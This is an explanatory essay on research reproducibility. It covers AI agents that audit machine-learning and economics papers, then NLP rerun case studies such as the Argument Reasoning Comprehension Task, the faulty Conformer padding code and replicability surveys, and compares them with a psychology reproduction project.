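*ReproRepo* (2026) tests whether agents can spot problems that people have already complained about on the GitHub pages of 1,149 recent papers from major machine-learning conferences. The agents read each paper and its code, without running anything, and list the obstacles they expect. The best of four agents, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a human complaint for about 90% of the papers.

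This is a generous test, because one related problem is enough and an agent that lists many problems is more likely to include one. The agents were better at finding the general area of a fault than its exact location. The study relies on papers that had already received complaints, so the 90% is not an estimate of how common such problems are in machine-learning papers generally.

### A comparison with economics

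Missing code is less of an issue in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), which audited 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. A replication package contains the materials for repeating an article's calculations. A language model tried to repeat the calculations and compared the results with the published ones. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

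This sounds worse than it may be, because a single discrepancy is enough. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 100 numbers, and each has an independent 98.5% chance of matching. The probability of at least one mismatch is then

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ = 78%

An audit that counts an article as a failure if any number differs can report a 78% failure rate even when nearly all the individual numbers match. The numbers in a real article are not independent, and the 78% figure does not measure how many of them differed or by how much. It does suggest that perfect agreement across a whole article is unusual, even when the authors have published a replication package.

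The same workflow made a calculation in each of 496 articles more than ten times faster, with similar or better accuracy. To do this, the agent must have interpreted those calculations fairly well, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain all the discrepancies it flagged. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models.

### Agent errors and real failures

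When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the fault may lie with the paper, its artifacts or the agent. Researchers can tell these apart by testing agents on papers that people have already reproduced. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 social science papers. Their agents received the original data and a structured description of the methods, but not the paper, its code or its results. A program then compared the new tables with the published ones cell by cell, and another step traced each discrepancy to its cause.

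Because people had already confirmed that these 48 papers reproduce, a mismatch must come from the agents, the description they received, or details the paper left out. A control group of ICML papers that people had also confirmed reproduce would show how many of the failures in SAI's audit came from the agents.

Agents can also be confidently wrong about basic facts. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (14 October 2025), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviewed a submission that used four OpenAI models. It stated that gpt-5, o3, o4-mini and gpt-4.1 did not exist in OpenAI's public interface. All four were available at the time, but they were probably newer than the agent's training data. The agent also objected that the submission contained no experimental results, and that objection does not depend on this mistake.

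Newer models miss fewer errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors in policy evaluation papers that language models detect. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a test on papers with a single error each. These figures measure recall, so a model that scores well could still report many problems that do not exist.

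A rerun's success also depends on the agent's training. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, which was trained to replicate papers using an automatic judge whose ratings agreed with human assessments. Faraday is based on a model with 27 billion parameters and directs other coding agents. On papers not seen in its training, it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All three attempted the same papers, so some of the weaker agents' failures were not caused by the papers.

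The most reliable findings from these projects are specific and quick for a person to check, such as a missing script or a wrong parameter count. A low percentage of reproduced claims is weaker evidence against the papers, because it also reflects the agents' mistakes and the experiments they lacked the resources to run. A high percentage doesn't prove that the published scores are right either, since a lenient judge can accept a small experiment or one that avoids the difficult cases.

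## What a matching or differing score says about the published claim

A rerun can support a paper's claim without reproducing any of its scores, and matching every score doesn't show that the claim is right. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between values, findings and conclusions. A value is a number, such as an accuracy of 80.4%. A finding is a relationship between values, such as one system scoring higher than another. A conclusion is a broader statement that authors infer from their findings, and researchers can draw different conclusions from the same findings.

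Cohen and colleagues take their examples from their own work on negation in medical texts. They found that phrases such as "is not involved in" were more common in clinical notes than in journal articles, while negative prefixes, as in "unknown", were more common in the articles. They concluded that the two kinds of text express negation very differently. But one value, the average frequency of negation, differed by a factor of about two between two of their papers, even though both used the same texts.

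Even agreement between two values can be hard to judge. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated a range for the entropy of written English, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. In 1978 Cover and King used a different method, got 1.3 bits, and wrote that this "agrees well with Shannon's estimate". Cohen and colleagues could not work out how Cover and King had compared their single number with Shannon's range.

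### When the scores move but the ranking may hold

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 80.4 for system A and 80.0 for system B, and a rerun moves each score up or down by 0.5 points. A still scores higher in three of the four possible outcomes, but if A's score falls and B's rises, B leads by 0.6 points.

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | 80.9 | 80.5 | 0.4 |
| Both fall | 79.9 | 79.5 | 0.4 |
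| A rises, B falls | 80.9 | 79.5 | 1.4 |
| A falls, B rises | 79.9 | 80.5 | −0.6 |

Neither score reproduces in any of these cases, but A stays ahead in three of them. When both scores change for the same reason, such as a different scoring script, they often move in the same direction and A keeps its lead. Random seeds affect each system separately, so they can reverse the lead.

The risk from seeds is easy to estimate. If both systems vary as much as Ma and Hovy's program, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.34 points. The published gap and the gap in the rerun each vary by that much, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

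0.34 × √2 = 0.48 points

If nothing else is known about the two systems, a published lead of 0.4 points has about a 20% chance of reversing in a rerun, and a lead of one point has about a 2% chance.

### Six systems that reproduced, and a conclusion that did not

In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) reran six systems from a 2018 competition. Each test question gave a claim, a reason for it and two unstated assumptions, and the system had to pick the one that made the reason support the claim. For example, the claim might be that colleges should require foreign language classes, and the reason that the job market rewards language skills. The reason supports the claim if the reward applies to every job, but not if language skills don't matter in some industries.

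People without training in the task got 79.8% of the questions right. The best of the 21 systems, GIST, got 71.2%, and the organisers concluded that the task was feasible for NLP systems.

Rodrigues and colleagues chose the top four systems and two lower-ranked ones. They ran the released code for five and rebuilt the sixth, TakeLab, from its description. They did not contact the original authors, and no system took one person more than about two working days.

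| System | Published accuracy | Rerun | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIST | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| BLCU NLP | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.466 |
| ECNU | 0.604 | 0.583 | 0.498 |
| NLITrans | 0.590 | 0.623 | 0.555 |
| SNU IDS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.503 |
| TakeLab | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.523 |

On the original data, only TakeLab's score matched exactly, while the other five differed from the published scores by 0.002 to 0.036. The description of TakeLab left out some details, so Rodrigues and colleagues tried several input lengths and two software libraries, and that search may partly explain the match.

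NLITrans overtook ECNU in the rerun, although Belz and colleagues describe the ranking as exactly the same. The other 14 pairs of systems kept their order. The swap is unsurprising, because ECNU's published lead amounted to about six of the test's 444 questions. By the usual standards of NLP reruns, this one reproduced both the scores and the findings.

The problem was in the data. The people who wrote the questions usually wrote the wrong assumption first and changed as few words as possible to produce the right one, often by adding or removing "not". A system could therefore do better than chance by looking for words like "not", without considering the argument. The organisers knew about such clues and had described a way to remove them, but did not apply it to the competition's data.

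In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao, who had entered NLITrans in the competition, got 77% with the language model BERT, only three points below the untrained people. They found that the clues accounted for all of BERT's success.

To correct the data, Niven and Kao added a second copy of each question with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became the right answer. A system that uses only the assumptions will choose the same one both times and be right exactly once, so its accuracy will be 50%.

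All six systems scored lower on the corrected data. GIST fell by 0.214 from its rerun score, while TakeLab, whose rerun score was already close to chance, fell by only 0.018. Rodrigues and colleagues describe the new scores as below the random baseline. This is true of five systems if the baseline is 0.527, the accuracy a random guesser got in the competition, but the expected accuracy from guessing is 0.5. Only NLITrans was clearly above both figures. Only four of the 15 pairs of systems kept their published order, but the order means little when scores are this close to chance.

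The findings therefore no longer supported the organisers' conclusion, although nearly all of them had been reproduced. More reruns on the original data would not have helped, because both the training and test questions contained the clues.

### Reproducible scores from faulty code

A matching score also doesn't rule out mistakes in the program. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay*, examined six widely used implementations of the Conformer, a neural network for recognising and translating speech. Such programs add padding to the shorter recordings in a batch. The padding should not affect the results, but in all six implementations the results depended on how many recordings were in a batch.

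Papi and colleagues traced this to three faults in how the programs handled padding. They wrote a correct version, then put the faults back in to measure their effect on speech recognition. The table gives word error rates, which are roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words. It also gives results with CTC compression, which shortens the sequences the network has to process.

| Recordings per batch | Correct code | Correct code with compression | Faulty code | Faulty code with compression |
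|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52 | 10.64 | 11.32 | 10.39 |
| 10 | 10.52 | 10.64 | 14.25 | 10.34 |
| 100 | 10.52 | 10.64 | 54.56 | 10.81 |

With batches of one or ten, the faulty code still did better than earlier systems built on a different type of network, which had error rates of 15.6 and 26.6 on the same test. A researcher would have had no reason to suspect its scores. Each batch size gave the same score every time, so another team using the same code and settings would have reproduced the result.

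The faults also produced a false finding. With the correct code, compression made recognition slightly worse, though not statistically significantly. With the faulty code, it reduced errors significantly at every batch size, probably because shorter sequences need less padding. Similarly, for translation into eight languages, compression raised the average BLEU score by 0.29 points with the correct code and by 0.5 to 4.1 points with the faulty code. A lab that had only the faulty code could have published compression as a clear improvement, and rerunning that code exactly would have given the same scores.

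Each of the three faults was present in five of the six implementations, so switching to another one might not have revealed the mistake. Agreement between separately written programs is weaker evidence when a detail is easy to get wrong or when programmers borrow from each other's code.

### Drummond's case against exact reruns

In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond (2009) argued that exact reruns are hardly worth doing, because a second experiment convinces by differing from the first. Drummond was replying to Sonnenburg and co-workers' call for sharing the full code.

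Drummond's example is the speed of light. In 1671 Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and explained this by the time light took to arrive. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, such as irregularities in the motion of Jupiter and its moons. James Bradley convinced most of them more than 50 years later, when he discovered shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could also explain. Observing Io again with Rømer's telescope would not have ruled out the other explanations.

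Drummond considered an exact rerun the weakest possible kind of reproduction. It can show that the authors did what they reported, so it is useful mainly against fraud, and Drummond did not think fraud was common enough to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

The competition systems and the Conformer both support much of this argument. Changing the data or the batch size revealed the clues and the faults, which an exact rerun would not have revealed.

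But Drummond underestimated what exact reruns can find. Most of the failures in earlier sections came from missing settings, faulty scoring code, a wrong column in a data file, or far too low scores for a rival system, rather than from fraud. When the code works, a rerun is also the quickest way to look for such problems. Each competition system took two days or less.

Exact reruns also make the more informative tests possible. If Rodrigues and colleagues had tested GIST only on the corrected data and got 0.500, its developers could have blamed the team's setup. The 0.714 on the original data makes that explanation implausible. Papi and colleagues needed working code before they could vary the batch size.

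Drummond later extended the argument in another article, which prompted a reply in R-bloggers' *Reproducible Research* (2012). Its writer more or less agreed with all of Drummond's objections but reached the opposite conclusion. These views are consistent, because one can accept that an exact rerun proves little about a scientific idea and still want every paper to pass one, just as one wants a paper's arithmetic to be correct.

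### Two readings of the low match rate

The low rate of exact matches gives researchers reason to be cautious about small reported gains. Many NLP papers claim progress because a new system beats an older one by a fraction of a point. In the 2021 pool, about half of the completed pairs differed by more than 1%, which is 0.8 points for a published score of 80. Rerunning Bohnet and colleagues' tagger erased its average lead of 0.29 points over an earlier one. Belz and colleagues note the concern that results that change so easily may not be robust or generalize.

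Statistical tests do not fully protect against this. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on how to evaluate NLP systems. One problem it lists is that small samples exaggerate the effects researchers detect. On a small test set, only a large apparent lead counts as statistically significant, so the leads that pass the test tend to be overestimates. Selective reporting would exaggerate them further.

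The other reading is that a score is a measurement, and measurements vary, so a small difference between runs doesn't mean that anything is broken. If a system's accuracy varies by half a point between runs, printing it to two decimals overstates its precision, and failing to match the last digit is normal. On this view, the match rate mostly reflects how many digits authors print. They should report a range or an average with its standard deviation, and later teams should check whether their scores are consistent with it, or use a measure of spread such as CV*.

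This second view is right about seeds and rounding, but much of the variation in the pool has other causes. A range from one team's repeated runs does not account for differences caused by a missing setting or a scoring script that uses the wrong formula. Training the faulty Conformer with 20 seeds would have given Papi and colleagues a range around the wrong value.

Under either reading, if half a point of variation is normal, a lead of 0.4 points from single runs is weak evidence that one system is better, even if nobody made a mistake. A team that wants to confirm such a lead should run both systems several times in the same environment and score them with the same script. If it compares its own new score with a number copied from an old paper, differences between the two setups could also explain the gap.

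The readings differ on how much a mismatch should count against the original paper. The evidence favours Belz and colleagues' caution that a lower score in a rerun does not discredit the original. ECNU's score fell by 0.021 in the rerun of the competition systems, but Rodrigues and colleagues had to guess its software versions, its word embeddings and the way it combined several models. NLITrans's score rose by 0.033, although they had only a smaller version of one of its components. Neither change is much evidence about the quality of the original work.

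A mismatch is stronger evidence against a paper's claim if someone has found the cause of the mismatch, as with the metric BaryScore, whose reported lead over other metrics was false. It is also stronger evidence if many reruns under well-documented conditions all fall short of the published score.

### How often researchers report failure

Surveys give a rough idea of how often a rerun's failure extends beyond the exact scores. The survey in *NLP Community Perspectives on Replicability* (Mieskes, Fort and colleagues, 2019) received 225 responses, 130 of them from people who had tried to replicate someone else's work. These 130 people could select several outcomes and gave 211 answers in total.

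| Outcome with other people's work | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Same general conclusions or same figures | about 40% |
| System ran, but results were significantly different | 33.6% |
| Could not rebuild or rerun the system | 23.1% |

The last two rows add up to 56.7% of answers, though Belz and colleagues cite this figure as the share of attempts that failed to reach the same conclusions. Someone who succeeded with three papers and failed with one could tick both outcomes, and each would count once. The survey therefore shows that failure is a common experience, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

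The same problem affects the results for researchers' own work. Mieskes and colleagues write that researchers fully succeeded in replicating their own work in only 23.1% of cases, but 23.1% is the share of answers that reported the same figures, and 156 people gave 234 answers. About 54 people, or 35%, must therefore have ticked that option. About twice as many answers (47.0%) reported the same general conclusions. Conclusions seem to be reproduced more often than values, as Cohen and colleagues' distinction would suggest.

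The 2024 survey by Thomson and colleagues was no more encouraging. Of the 120 researchers who had tried to recreate other people's work, only three said they always got broadly the same results, and the most common answer was "sometimes". Both surveys may have attracted people especially interested in reproducibility, including some who had bad experiences with it.

### A comparison with psychology

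*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) offers a comparison from outside computing. It describes how 67 teams, all following the same protocol, tried to recalculate the results of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in the journal *Psychological Science*. The journal and the Institute for Replication collaborated on the project.

| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly | Not reproducible |
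|---|---|---|---|
| Final data, ready for analysis | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

The percentages are shares of the 67 reports, so an article with two reports counts twice. Starting from the raw data means repeating all the earlier steps, such as excluding participants and calculating new variables. Researchers had shared these steps less often. The final data were fully available in 74.6% of cases, and the raw data in 46.3%.

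Missing data explain part of the gap between the two rows. Assuming only cases with complete data can be fully reproducible, 39 of the 50 with complete final data succeeded (78%), compared with 19 of the 31 with complete raw data (61%). The rest of the gap probably comes from undocumented decisions and missing scripts for cleaning the data. Several of the differences in earlier sections also came from preprocessing that NLP papers did not describe.

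In the 2021 NLP pool, every score matched in only two of 34 paper pairs (6%), but comparing this with psychology's 58.2% is unfair to NLP. Recalculating an average or a regression from a finished data file usually involves no randomness and takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. It is like rescoring saved outputs in NLP, which can also give identical results. Most NLP reruns instead train a system from scratch, with different random numbers, software or hardware, and dozens of scores may have to match for a single paper. The psychology teams also worked with very recent articles, whose files and software had had less time to disappear.

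58.2% is low, considering how much easier the task is. It suggests that incomplete sharing and poor documentation would cause problems for NLP even if training were perfectly repeatable. Brodeur and colleagues found that 87.5% of the articles with clear instructions were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with about half of those with unclear instructions or none. Authors who write clear instructions may also be more careful in general, so the instructions may explain only part of this difference.

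The psychology teams also found that reproducible results can contain errors. They noted at least one coding or statistical reporting problem in 42 of the 67 reports (about 63%). They judged the article fully reproducible from the final data in 39 reports, so at least 14 of those must also have noted a problem. About 60% of the articles with problems had only minor ones, while the rest had at least one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation.
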